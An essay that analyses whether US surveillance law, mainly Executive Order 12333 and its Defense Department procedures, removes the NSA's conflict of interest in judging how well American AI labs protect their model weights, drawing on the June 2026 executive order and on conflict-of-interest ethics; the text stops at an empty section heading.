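# Do US-Person Surveillance Limits Remove Intelligence Agencies' Conflicts of Interest in Assessing American AI Labs?

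## How US intelligence agencies came to assess American AI labs

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and breaks into foreign computer systems for the US government. Since June 2026 it has also had a formal role in testing American artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump signed an executive order that put the agency's director in charge of deciding which AI models are good enough at hacking to need special handling before release. Some people would also have the agency judge how well AI labs, the companies that build these models, protect them from theft. Whether an agency that itself steals secrets can judge this fairly depends a good deal on what the law lets it do to American companies.

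### Why labs need an outside judge

The most valuable thing in an AI lab is a trained model, which consists of numbers called weights and fits on a set of disks. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's safeguards. Labs publicly describe how they guard their weights, but outsiders mostly have to trust these descriptions. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that some intelligence officials fear China could steal the labs' unreleased work, and noted that the labs secure and police themselves.

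An ordinary security audit does not show whether an AI lab could withstand a state intelligence service. Auditors typically compare a company's controls with a published standard, and such standards mostly address criminals and careless employees. A state intelligence service can hoard software flaws that nobody else has found, recruit someone on the staff, or tamper with equipment before it reaches the building, and it can spend years doing so. Judging whether a lab could resist this requires knowing how such services work, and governments keep most of that knowledge secret. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* concludes that AI companies cannot protect unreleased models alone and need the government's help. The White House seems to agree. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum that, according to Government Executive's *Trump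 memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), directs national security agencies to guard frontier models (the most capable ones) and their data centers from foreign adversaries.

The NSA is not the only body that could judge the labs. Researchers at RAND, a policy research organization, have set out several ways to govern the security of frontier AI. In one, the government authorizes developers for federal use. In another, an industry consortium certifies the firms that comply. In a looser version, the labs regulate themselves and the government contributes standards, intelligence and technical expertise. Each of these still requires people who know what a competent state attack looks like, and in the United States those people tend to work for intelligence agencies. VandeHei calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red-team top models, meaning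 to attack them with permission to find their weaknesses. That is an overstatement, because a small civilian office had by then tested dozens of models. The claim is sound on staff numbers, though, since tens of thousands of people work at the NSA's headquarters compound in Fort Meade, Maryland.

### The NSA's two jobs

The National Security Agency (NSA) both attacks and defends, and *Executive Order 12333* (1981) lists the two duties together. The order, which President George W. Bush last amended in 2008, sets out what each US intelligence agency does. Under section 1.7(c)(1), the NSA's director collects signals intelligence, "including through clandestine means", for foreign intelligence and counterintelligence purposes. Signals intelligence is information gained by intercepting communications or entering computer systems. The next two items give the director control over all signals intelligence,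 so no other department may do this work unless the Secretary of Defense delegates it.

A few lines down, section 1.7(c)(6) makes the same director National Manager for National Security Systems, the government's most sensitive networks, such as those that carry intelligence or military commands. The director is responsible for keeping foreign services out of these networks, which means finding and closing the same kinds of weakness that the agency's collectors look for elsewhere. The NSA's reputation as a defender comes from this overlap, since people who regularly break into systems know which defenses fail.

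The NSA's protective job covers government systems, and a private lab's network does not become one just because its contents are valuable. Section 1.7(c) gives the NSA neither a duty to protect AI companies nor a power to inspect them. The agency works with industry as a partner. Its AI Security Center publishes guidance on protecting training data, models and the whole development process from attack and theft, and takes inquiries from companies that want to work with it. A lab that let the NSA look at its defenses under this arrangement would be doing so voluntarily.

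### The civilian office that came first

The Commerce Department handled model testing before the NSA had any formal role. In 2024 the department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Anthropic and OpenAI signed testing agreements with it that August. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with three more developers, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of models before deployment, including some models that were still unreleased, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*.

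CAISI took the announcement down within days because the White House was sensitive about it, according to the Washington Post, as cited in Uren's *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026). Commerce officials and national security aides were then fighting over who should test models, and the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity, had proposed a new evaluation center under the Director of National Intelligence. Uren argued that the intelligence agencies should take part because of what they know about hacking, but should not run the process, since a model might also help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon and the NSA has no special expertise in that. The administration's plans, as described in May in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), instead appeared to favor putting intelligence agencies in the lead.

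On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cites reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing results from its tests of frontier models. Budd praised the NSA's expertise and asked that the NSA and CAISI work together, with CAISI free to publish where possible. That did not happen. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, describes an office with a budget of $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. Two former government officials told the AP that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House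 office.

The center still publishes on how to test models, although the story says it no longer publishes its research. On November 24 it released draft guidance for public comment, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). But it has stopped publishing results for particular models, which outsiders would need to check the government's judgment.

### The order of June 2, 2026

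On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. In May he had rejected a version that asked developers for access 90 days in advance, saying hours before the signing ceremony that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Section 3 of the signed order gave three officials 60 days to build a testing system: the Secretary of the Treasury; the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA's director; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, is only one of the parties they must consult.

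The officials start with a classified benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks that measures "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly how well a model can hack. They must also set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They may share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab isn't guaranteed to see its own model's results.

The order then leaves "such a determination" to the NSA's director, who must consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and others but need not follow their advice. The phrase could refer to the threshold, to the verdict on a given model, or to both, and Senator Budd took it to cover the decision to share results as well. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads it as covering both the threshold and the verdict, and objects because one official would then set the standard and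 decide who meets it. Under any of these readings, a developer cannot opt out of this stage. Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, is quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* as saying that a company can decline to join the program but cannot decline the label.

Government access to the model is the voluntary part. A developer may ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may help choose those partners. They get the model early so that they can strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure. The text counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news accounts often count from the later public release. David Sacks, a White House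 adviser on AI who reportedly led the opposition to the 90-day draft, welcomed the shorter period because, he said, labs could now comply without delaying a launch.

For a lab worried about the NSA, the most important part of the order is its conditions on access, which call for "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". A "use" requirement could, for instance, bar the NSA from using a model it receives for testing in its own operations. But the order leaves the content of these requirements to the framework that officials would negotiate with developers. Under section 5, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court, so a lab's protection depends on what it gets in writing.

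Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes the government to require a license, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model.

### The framework of August 2026

On August 3 a White House official said the framework had been completed by its deadline but would not say what was in it, Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day officials went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House did not plan to publish the framework and had not done so by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). By then the secrecy had already led to a lawsuit against federal agencies, which Hale (2026) covered in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

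Outsiders know about the framework from people whom officials or participants briefed. These people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model is a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and that the framework does not clearly define either phrase. This description does not obviously match the order, which bases the designation on a hacking score, and nobody has publicly explained how the two fit together. The framework does not cover open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, but sources told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that officials were considering extending it to them.

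During the 30 days, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and a mix of officials would review them. Employees would have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took this to mean the lab's own employees, who would then have to go without their newest model while the government examined it. Officials also asked for versions close to launch rather than early checkpoints. It is unclear from the published accounts whether the secure environments belong to the lab or the government, or who checks that they are secure.

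It is hard to tell how much of this is in operation. The government was reviewing models before the framework existed. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in June the government used export controls to effectively take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market, then worked with the company on security before letting them return. The government also worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July. In late August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models". *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (Defense One, 2026) notes that "access" can mean several things, including the NSA's own use of commercial models, and that Kosiba's remarks did not show that the voluntary program was fully running.

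By December VandeHei was describing much firmer oversight, in which the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several. This is separate from the administration's request that labs pause some research on breaking encryption. The account names no models or sources, so it deserves some caution. If it is right, the ban on mandatory licensing restrains the government less in practice than its text suggests.

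### Testing a model and assessing a lab

Section 3 is entirely about what a model can do. A tester gives the model hacking tasks, checks whether it finds and exploits the flaws, and records a score. This requires the model and a safe place to run it, but no knowledge of the lab's network.

A security assessment for theft risk examines who can reach a lab's model weights, how the lab screens its staff, and whether an intruder could copy a very large file without anyone noticing. A serious assessment includes an attempt to break in. If the assessor does it well, the result is a list of working routes to the weights, which would be extremely useful to a thief.

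The order does not expressly assign this work to anyone. Section 1 declares a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but no later section directs an agency to inspect a lab. The June memorandum on guarding frontier models contains a general instruction that might support such inspections but does not assign them. Some known episodes come close to such an inspection. The framework's secure storage and access logs are security measures, though they protect one model for one month. In 2025 tests of AI products, which CyberScoop reported, researchers found a way to take over another user's AI agent with a 50 percent success rate. That is a real security finding about a product on sale, but it does not show whether a foreign service could steal a model's weights.

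There is no public evidence that the NSA or any other US agency has assessed how well an American lab protects its own model weights. Such an assessment could be classified or covered by a nondisclosure agreement, so the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that none has happened. As far as outsiders can tell, having the NSA judge lab security is still a proposal, and the agency's testing of models is the closest thing to a precedent.

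The objection to the proposal is that the NSA would have a conflict of interest. Assessing a lab means learning how to break into it, and the NSA's spying work gives it reasons to want ways into computer systems and to keep quiet about those it finds. This could distort what it looks for in a lab and what it reports. The usual reply is that American labs have little to fear from the NSA, because US law limits its spying on Americans and the US government wants the labs to be safe.

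## The argument that surveillance law removes the conflict of interest

This argument is appealing because an agency that may not spy on an American lab seems to gain nothing from knowing how to break into it, and so the NSA would have no reason to report dishonestly. Whether the law therefore removes the conflict of interest depends on what a conflict of interest is, which philosophers and professional bodies have defined fairly precisely.

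### What counts as a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest needs a duty and something that competes with it. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*, Thompson (1993) called these the primary and secondary interests. For a doctor testing a drug, the primary interest is valid research, and the secondary interest might be shares in the manufacturer. A conflict exists when judgment about the primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (Thompson, quoted in TRREE's research-ethics glossary, *Conflict of interest*).

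In 2009, an Institute of Medicine committee built on Thompson's work in a National Academies chapter, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, which defines a conflict as circumstances that create a risk of undue influence. The doctor with shares therefore has a conflict from the first day of the trial, however honestly she runs it. The committee judged situations rather than people because outsiders can rarely tell what motivated a decision, and often can't judge the decision until it has caused harm. Similarly, a lab that received a clean report from the NSA could not tell whether the agency had found nothing or had left something out.

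In *Michael Davis' Commentary on "Taking a Position of Influence"*, the philosopher describes the danger as a loss of reliability, because pressures, loyalties or commitments can make a competent expert less likely to do the job as other competent experts would. The expert may favor their own side without noticing, or overcorrect and lean the other way. For instance, an NSA team eager to prove it was hiding nothing could exaggerate trivial flaws.

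These definitions don't fit a spy agency perfectly. The OECD guidelines limit conflicts of interest to those involving an official's "private-capacity interests". Gathering foreign intelligence is the NSA's legal duty, so it is hardly a private interest. The Institute of Medicine committee calls a clash between two duties a conflict of obligation when neither clearly outranks the other. On a strict reading, then, the NSA would have no conflict of interest. But Davis and Johnston (2009), in *Conflict of Interest in Four Professions*, point out that some professions use "conflict of interest" for both kinds of conflict, as when one lawyer represents both sides of a case. The broader usage makes more sense for an assessor, because anyone who agrees to assess a lab's security accepts that honest reporting comes first in that job, and a legitimate wish for intelligence can bias a report as much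 as greed can.

Officials often sort conflicts of interest into actual, potential and apparent ones. Training slides from the OECD (2026) define an actual conflict as an interest that clashes with a duty now, and a potential conflict as one that could arise in a future role. An apparent or "perceived" conflict is one that a reasonable observer could see even if none exists. By these definitions the NSA's conflict over lab security is potential, since nobody has publicly given it the job of assessing the labs. People who say that surveillance law solves the problem are in effect claiming that the conflict would be only apparent if the agency had that job.

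Some ethicists distrust these labels. The Institute of Medicine committee objected that contrasting "actual" with "perceived" conflicts implies that a conflict is real only once someone gives in to temptation, which is a different offense, such as malpractice. *The troublesome semantics of conflict of interest* (1992) also complains that people misuse "apparent" and "potential", and sees no moral failing in merely having a conflict. Davis finds a use for "apparent" conflicts, which he defines as those that more information would dispel. The NSA would struggle to supply that information because so much of its work is classified.

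The committee also judges how severe a conflict is, based on the likelihood of undue influence and the harm that could result. The likelihood depends on the value of the secondary interest, the length and closeness of the relationship, and the assessor's discretion. The harm depends on what is at stake, how widely the consequences spread and how accountable the assessor is. The NSA's existing role in testing models is weak on accountability. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, notes that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Surveillance law mainly reduces the value of the secondary interest, by limiting what the agency could do with a way into a lab.

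### The six premises

A motive is something the agency stands to gain, and a legal power is permission to do what would bring the gain. The NSA may have the power to intercept a foreign fisheries ministry and no wish to do so. It may also want an American lab's research notes and have no power to take them. Surveillance law limits powers, whereas a conflict of interest arises from motives. Getting from a limit on the agency's powers to the absence of a conflict takes six premises:

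1. The conflict consists in the agency's wish to collect intelligence from the labs it assesses.
2. American labs are US persons, a legal category that covers citizens, permanent residents and most companies incorporated in the United States.
3. The law bars the agency from collecting intelligence against US persons.
4. Little of value about the labs reaches the agency around that bar.
5. The agency obeys the law.
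6. The agency's other interests favor well-protected labs.

Therefore the conflict is mostly theoretical for domestic developers.

Nobody seems to have made this argument in full in print. This section reconstructs its premises, mostly from official assurances that each support one part of it. The closest published version is *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley* (2026), an essay by Anne Neuberger for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Neuberger became the NSA's first chief risk officer after the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the agency's surveillance files. She writes that broad collection of data about Americans is unlawful and that "we are all on the same side", but the essay is about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of AI and does not discuss security assessments. She also thinks it is never enough to ask whether a practice is lawful, and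 that whether it is wise matters more.

The argument depends mainly on the legal limits on surveilling Americans. According to ODNI and the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence*, agencies need an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to target Americans, with limited exceptions such as emergencies. Even this official assurance describes a restriction rather than a ban, since the court can permit the targeting. How much the law restricts spying on a company depends on the texts of Executive Order 12333 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

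The premise that American labs are US persons is probably the argument's safest where the companies themselves are concerned. But the category may not cover the foreign nationals they employ or any subsidiaries and data centers they have abroad.

The NSA's description of its work casts some doubt on the idea that little information reaches it despite the limits on surveilling US persons. The NSA says it collects the communications of its foreign targets "irrespective of the provider that carries them", so it can collect a target's messages even when the target uses an American company's service. Section 702 of FISA let the agency target foreigners abroad until it lapsed in June 2026, and collection under it also included the messages of Americans in contact with those targets, according to Just Security. The relevant evidence is how much agencies learn about labs while watching foreigners,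 and what they are allowed to keep.

Intelligence agencies have made many statements about obeying the law. An archived NSA page says that each employee must know and obey the law "to the fullest". Kosiba, the deputy director, promised in August that humans would "double-, triple-check" the agency's use of AI for compliance, Defense One reported. These statements describe a duty and an intention, but the agencies' compliance record is better evidence of whether they obey the law. That record can be considered under the Institute of Medicine committee's test, because past behavior in similar situations may count in estimating how likely undue influence is.

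The claim that the agency's other interests favor well-protected labs has real support. The Cipher Brief argues that stolen unreleased models could strengthen China's military and help its hackers find new software flaws. The NSA's AI security center, now called the *Super Intelligence Security Center*, promotes secure AI in national security systems and the defense industry. The main evidence on this claim is how the government has treated the labs. It also matters whether an agency that wants to keep China out of a lab would want the lab's defenses to be strong enough to keep the agency out too.

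No official assurance covers the first premise, that the conflict of interest is the agencies' wish to collect from the labs. Published critics of the June order mostly worry about other things. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) asks whether agencies that have lost staff or leaders can do the testing, and who has the final say over a release. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centers run the tests, because AI developers do not pay them and they would have no stake in the result. But these centers depend on the agencies that sponsor them, so the proposal protects against pressure from the labs better than against pressure from the NSA.

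### How far a ban on spying can help

Other professions have long used rules to manage conflicts of interest. The law professor Kevin McMunigal, whose work Davis and Johnston discuss, separates rules against harm from rules against risk. In his example, a lawyer signs a book deal about a client's criminal case and then advises the client to reject a good settlement, probably because a trial would sell more books. A rule against harm would punish the bad advice, while a rule against risk would ban the book deal that tempts the lawyer to give it. Surveillance law resembles the rule against harm, because it restricts spying on the lab but does not stop an agency whose job is spying from assessing the lab.

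A rule against harm can still weaken a conflict of interest if people expect to be caught breaking it. Insider-trading law forbids executives to trade their company's shares on important nonpublic information. It deters them partly because trades leave records that a regulator can inspect. But executives may still own shares and decide how to present bad news, so the ban does not make them indifferent to the share price. The NSA's operations also leave records, but very few people outside the government can see them.

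Recusal goes further, since the person with the conflict withdraws from the decision. Davis considers an engineering professor who is applying for a research grant and whom a university vice president wants on the committee that awards the grants. The vice president suggests that the professor stay out of decisions on that application. Davis finds this inadequate, because the professor would still judge rival applications for the same limited pot of money, and the other members might favor a colleague. He advises the professor to decline the seat or give up the application. The argument is strongest for a complete and permanent ban on collecting from American labs, which would be like giving up the application because the agency would no longer be seeking the labs' information. A ban with exceptions is more like the vice president's suggestion that the professor stay on the committee and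 sit out some decisions.

Law firms also use information barriers, which they call screens. Lawyers on one matter are barred from discussing it with colleagues on a conflicting matter. The firm may also put them on separate floors and restrict access to files, though some screens rely on honor alone. Davis and Johnston note that a screen cannot make an unacceptable conflict acceptable, and that firms use screens to encourage clients to consent. The NSA could separate its assessors from its hackers in this way, although both would still answer to the same director. A ban on spying does not by itself create such a barrier, because a lab that invites assessors in shows them its secrets willingly.

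Congress was stricter with auditors. After the Enron accounting scandal, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 largely stopped accounting firms from selling services such as bookkeeping and investment advice to companies while auditing them. Auditors already had a duty to be honest, but the act removed much of the income that had tempted them to be dishonest. The equivalent for AI labs would be an assessor with no spying mission.

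Strict rules also have drawbacks. The Ash Center's *Avoiding Conflict over Conflicts of Interest* describes work by Thompson and Archon Fung, who criticize rules that kept an economist from working on federal student loan policy because she had student debt. A rule that excluded everyone with a stake in hacking might likewise exclude most skilled hackers. The Institute of Medicine committee would tolerate a conflict whose expected benefits outweigh its risks. Davis would sometimes tolerate one too, but only with the client's informed consent. A lab could consent to an NSA assessment, but it could hardly be well informed about interests the agency keeps secret.

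### An assessor that may never use what it learns

The strongest possible ban would forbid an agency that assesses a lab's defenses from ever using anything it learns there, against the lab or anyone else. Even if everyone obeyed the ban, a team that found ten ways to reach the model weights would still have to decide which of them to report and how serious to call each one.

If the agency's only interest was in spying on the lab, it now has no reason to leave anything out, and the argument succeeds. But suppose it already knew one of the ten routes from its work abroad, because the route depends on a flaw in software that foreign governments also use. If the agency reported the flaw, the software's maker would probably fix it, and the agency would lose a tool. The agency could stay silent without using anything it learned at the lab or spying on any American. The lab would then get a list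 of nine routes and think it was complete. It is unclear how often an assessor would face this choice, but a bar on collecting from US persons does not prevent it.

The NSA also has an interest in the labs as a customer. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reports that in May, Representative Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, called it "insane" not to give the agency "the most capable hacking tools". It also cites New York Times reporting that by August the NSA was using versions of Anthropic's Mythos experimentally, partly to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An assessor that wants a lab's product might go easy on the lab to protect the relationship, or use a harsh report to bargain for better access.

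The labs are becoming the NSA's rivals in codebreaking. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. This progress prompted the administration's request for a pause. The NSA has a reason to want the labs protected from Chinese theft, but a lab that can break codes might also expose weaknesses the agency relies on for its own codebreaking. The agency therefore has a stake in what a lab researches, and a finding that the lab's security is inadequate would be a convenient reason to ask the lab to stop that research. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used a security finding in this way, but it could do so without breaking any rule against spying on Americans.

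## What Executive Order 12333 protects when the US person is a company

Most NSA collection abroad takes place under Executive Order 12333, not under a statute. The order's privacy rules protect "United States persons", which section 3.5(k) of the White House text defines to include US citizens, foreigners whom the agency concerned knows to be permanent residents, and any "unincorporated association substantially composed of" such people. The term also covers "a corporation incorporated in the United States", unless it is "directed and controlled by a foreign government or governments".

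### Which labs count as US persons

Whether a company is a US person under Executive Order 12333 depends on where it is incorporated, not on the nationality of its shareholders, founders or staff, or the location of its computers. Anthropic and OpenAI are Delaware corporations, so they qualify. A start-up with a French owner and only French engineers would also qualify if it were incorporated in Delaware, but an American lab's foreign-incorporated subsidiary would not.

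The order does not mention limited liability companies, a common form of American business that is not strictly a corporation. They probably fall under a presumption in the NSA's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2022), the agency's annotated copy of Defense Department Manual 5240.01. The presumption requires analysts to treat an organization in the United States as a US person unless they have specific information to the contrary.

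A lab with a large foreign state investor is a harder case, because the order doesn't define "directed and controlled" or set an ownership percentage. If a foreign government's investment fund owned 30 percent of a Delaware lab and had one seat on its board, the founders would still run the company, so it would almost certainly remain a US person. With 60 percent, the fund could replace the board, which looks like control. But the word "and" suggests that a government must both direct and control the company, and it would be hard to say that the foreign government directed the lab if the fund left every decision to the American managers. The NSA's lawyers would make the first judgment, and the lab might never hear about it.

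A lab that failed this test would lose a good deal of protection from surveillance. The rules for signals intelligence are in an annex to the manual, the Department of Defense's *Procedures Governing the Conduct of DoD Intelligence Activities* (2021). Where FISA does not apply, the annex lets the Attorney General approve up to a year of collection against a business in the United States that a foreign government openly directs and controls. The collection must seek significant foreign intelligence, but nobody has to show that the business has done anything wrong.

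The lab with the 60 percent investor could also lose some protection while remaining a US person. The manual lets the NSA intentionally collect foreign intelligence about an American organization if the agency reasonably believes that a foreign power directly or indirectly owns or controls the organization. "Owned or controlled" is easier to satisfy than "directed and controlled", and majority ownership alone might be enough.

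An unincorporated research group is a US person if citizens and permanent residents make up a substantial part of it, but the order does not specify how many that is. In a group of forty volunteers who train open models over the internet and have never formed a company, thirty would surely be enough, but fifteen might not be. The American members keep their own protection either way. The group could settle the matter by incorporating in Delaware, since a US corporation can be a US person even if all its members are foreign.

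### What agencies may collect about a company

Under section 2.3 of the order, agencies may collect, keep or share information about US persons only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. *The NSA's New SIGINT Annex* (2021), a legal commentary, notes that both the manual and its annex are based on this section.

Section 2.3 then lists ten kinds of information that the procedures "shall permit", so it grants permission as well as limiting it. Some of the ten hardly matter to an AI lab, such as overhead imagery and administrative records. These matter more:

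- information that is public, or that the agency collects with the consent of the person concerned
- foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, "including such information concerning corporations or other commercial organizations"
- information about people who might become intelligence sources, to judge whether they are suitable and credible
- information from a lawful personnel, physical or communications security investigation
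- information that an agency obtains incidentally and that may point to a crime

The clause on corporations is narrower than it sounds, because the order defines foreign intelligence as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organizations or persons, or of international terrorists. An American lab's design for its next model doesn't fit that definition. Its list of customers in Shanghai probably does, and so does its record of how foreign hackers have tried to misuse its models.

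The manual also requires the NSA to reasonably believe that a US company has "some relationship" with a foreign power, organization or person before intentionally collecting foreign intelligence about it. Any lab with a foreign customer meets this condition, so it excludes almost none. The more useful limits are that the information must be foreign intelligence and that the NSA must reasonably believe it needs the information for an authorized mission.

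Section 2.3(b) also contains the sentence that protects labs most directly. The FBI normally collects foreign intelligence inside the United States. Other agencies may do so when the intelligence is significant, but not "for the purpose of acquiring information concerning the domestic activities of United States persons". The manual defines domestic activities as those in the United States that have no significant connection with a foreign power, organization or person. A training run in Texas that an American lab plans and pays for by itself is clearly a domestic activity. The run might not be one if a foreign government's fund paid for it in return for early access to the model.

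This bar also depends on purpose, so the NSA may pursue information about a foreigner even if it learns about a lab's domestic work in the process. It applies only to collection within the United States and does not restrict the FBI.

### Limits on how agencies collect

Section 2.4 requires agencies to use "the least intrusive collection techniques feasible" within the United States or against US persons abroad. The NSA's manual applies this requirement by ranking the techniques. The agency starts with public sources or the consent of the person concerned. If these are not enough, it turns to cooperating sources, such as businesses, employers or foreign governments. It then turns to other lawful techniques that need neither a warrant nor the Attorney General's approval, and finally to techniques that need one or the other.

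This rule makes an invitation from a lab one of the NSA's preferred ways to learn about it, because consent comes ahead of almost every other method. The rule was written to keep agencies out of private places, but it gives them a reason to seek the kind of access that a security assessment provides.

Section 2.4 also bars the NSA from using some techniques. Only the FBI may conduct physical searches in the United States without consent, apart from narrow exceptions for military personnel and for some property already in the CIA's possession. The manual's definition of a physical search includes intrusions to obtain "stored electronic data", so if the NSA broke into a Texas data center over the internet and copied a model's weights, it would seem to be conducting a search that the order reserves for the FBI. According to Lawfare's summary of the manual, even the FBI would need a FISA warrant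 to conduct a physical search in the United States without consent.

Section 2.5 covers any technique that would require a warrant in a criminal investigation. The Attorney General may approve its use for intelligence purposes within the United States, or against a US person abroad, only after finding probable cause that it is directed against a foreign power or an agent of one. The Attorney General must also follow FISA where it applies. An American company becomes a foreign power's agent by knowingly doing something like spying or committing sabotage for it, not by having valuable secrets.

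However, a company's employee can be an agent of a foreign power even if the company is not. If the Attorney General found probable cause that a researcher was passing secrets to Chinese intelligence, surveillance of that researcher could lawfully pick up a great deal about the lab's work.

The Department of Defense annex applies similar limits to signals intelligence that FISA does not govern. The NSA may target a US person with that person's consent, or with the Attorney General's approval for up to 90 days. The Attorney General must find probable cause that the target is an agent, officer or employee of a foreign power, and the purpose of the collection must be to obtain significant foreign intelligence. An emergency exception for US persons abroad lasts 72 hours unless the Attorney General extends it.

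The annex defines a target as someone "from whom or about whom information is deliberately sought". An analyst who read a Canadian professor's email to find out what an American lab was building would therefore be targeting the lab, even without accessing the lab's systems. The annex also forbids "reverse targeting", which means collecting foreign communications to target a particular US person who could not otherwise be a target.

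The NSA can't get around these limits by having someone else do the work. Section 2.12 of the order forbids agencies from asking anyone to do what the order prohibits. If the NSA gives a foreign partner money or equipment for signals intelligence against a particular US person, the annex treats the operation as the NSA's own. Neither rule clearly covers a partner that spies on an American lab without being asked and then offers the NSA the results.

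The argument from surveillance law is therefore right about its central case. Outside emergencies, the NSA may not target an American lab's weights with a signals intelligence operation unless the lab consents or there is evidence that the lab works for a foreign power. If followed, these rules substantially protect a lab that worries mainly about its own government hacking it.

### How long the NSA may keep what it collects

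The manual and annex set time limits for the NSA to decide whether information about US persons is worth keeping. For signals intelligence, the annex's limits apply where the two conflict.

| Information | Time to evaluate it | Possible extension |
|---|---|---|
| Information about a US person that the NSA collected intentionally | 5 years | Up to 5 more, with approval from the director or a delegate |
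| Information about a US person that the NSA picked up while collecting on someone else in the United States | 5 years | Up to 5 more, with the same approval |
| Information about a US person that the NSA picked up while collecting on someone abroad | 25 years | Only as an exception to policy |
| Information about a US person that somebody volunteered | 5 years | Up to 5 more, with approval from the director or a delegate |
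| Signals intelligence that nobody has evaluated | 5 years | Up to 20 more, if the director certifies the need to Congress |

The NSA can keep some material for longer than these periods. If analysts decide that a foreign communication contains foreign intelligence, the agency may keep it permanently, including what it reveals about an American company. For encrypted signals intelligence, the five years start only when the agency has made the material readable. The NSA could therefore store an intercepted, encrypted copy of a lab's files for decades until it could decrypt them.

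The NSA must normally destroy private communications between people who are all in the United States. It must also destroy what it collects by mistakenly targeting a US person, although the director may waive this if, for example, the material contains significant foreign intelligence.

These rules protect a company's identity better than its trade secrets. They apply to "US person information", which the manual defines as information reasonably likely to identify a specific US person. The definition excludes product names, with the Ford Mustang and the Boeing 737 as examples, so an NSA report could presumably name a lab's model. A description of a new training method might not count either if it didn't include the lab's name. This makes sense in a privacy rule, since citizens mostly want agencies not to keep files on them, but a lab could lose a very valuable secret even if no report named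 the lab.

### Information that companies hold and agencies want

AI labs learn a lot about foreign threats. They can see which accounts try to use their models for hacking, and they may find traces of intruders in their own networks. Records of these threats are foreign intelligence even though an American company holds them. The NSA may therefore seek them by lawful means, most simply by asking the company for them.

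The NSA may also search communications it has already collected for information about a lab. The Department of Defense annex permits some searches using terms tied to US persons when the searches concern foreign hacking, under an internal policy that the NSA's director approves. The public version redacts some of the conditions. The Attorney General can approve other searches for up to 90 days, including searches about plans for a significant cyberattack. A lab under attack would probably welcome such searches, but if China is constantly trying to break into American labs, the NSA will often have a legitimate reason to search for information about them.

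Metadata, such as an email's addresses and time of sending, gets less protection than the content of a message. The NSA may trace chains of contacts through the metadata it holds, regardless of anyone's nationality or location, if it documents a foreign intelligence purpose. It could use a foreign researcher's address to find the American lab employees who write to that researcher, and then the people who write to those employees.

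Section 2.9 of the order also lets an agency have someone take part in an American organization without disclosing that person's connection to the agency, if approved procedures allow it and it is essential to a lawful purpose. The manual permits this, for instance, to identify a US person who might become a source. An intelligence agency may therefore sometimes have an undisclosed presence at an American company without accusing the company of wrongdoing, though the participant generally may not try to influence the company.

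### Information from an invited assessment

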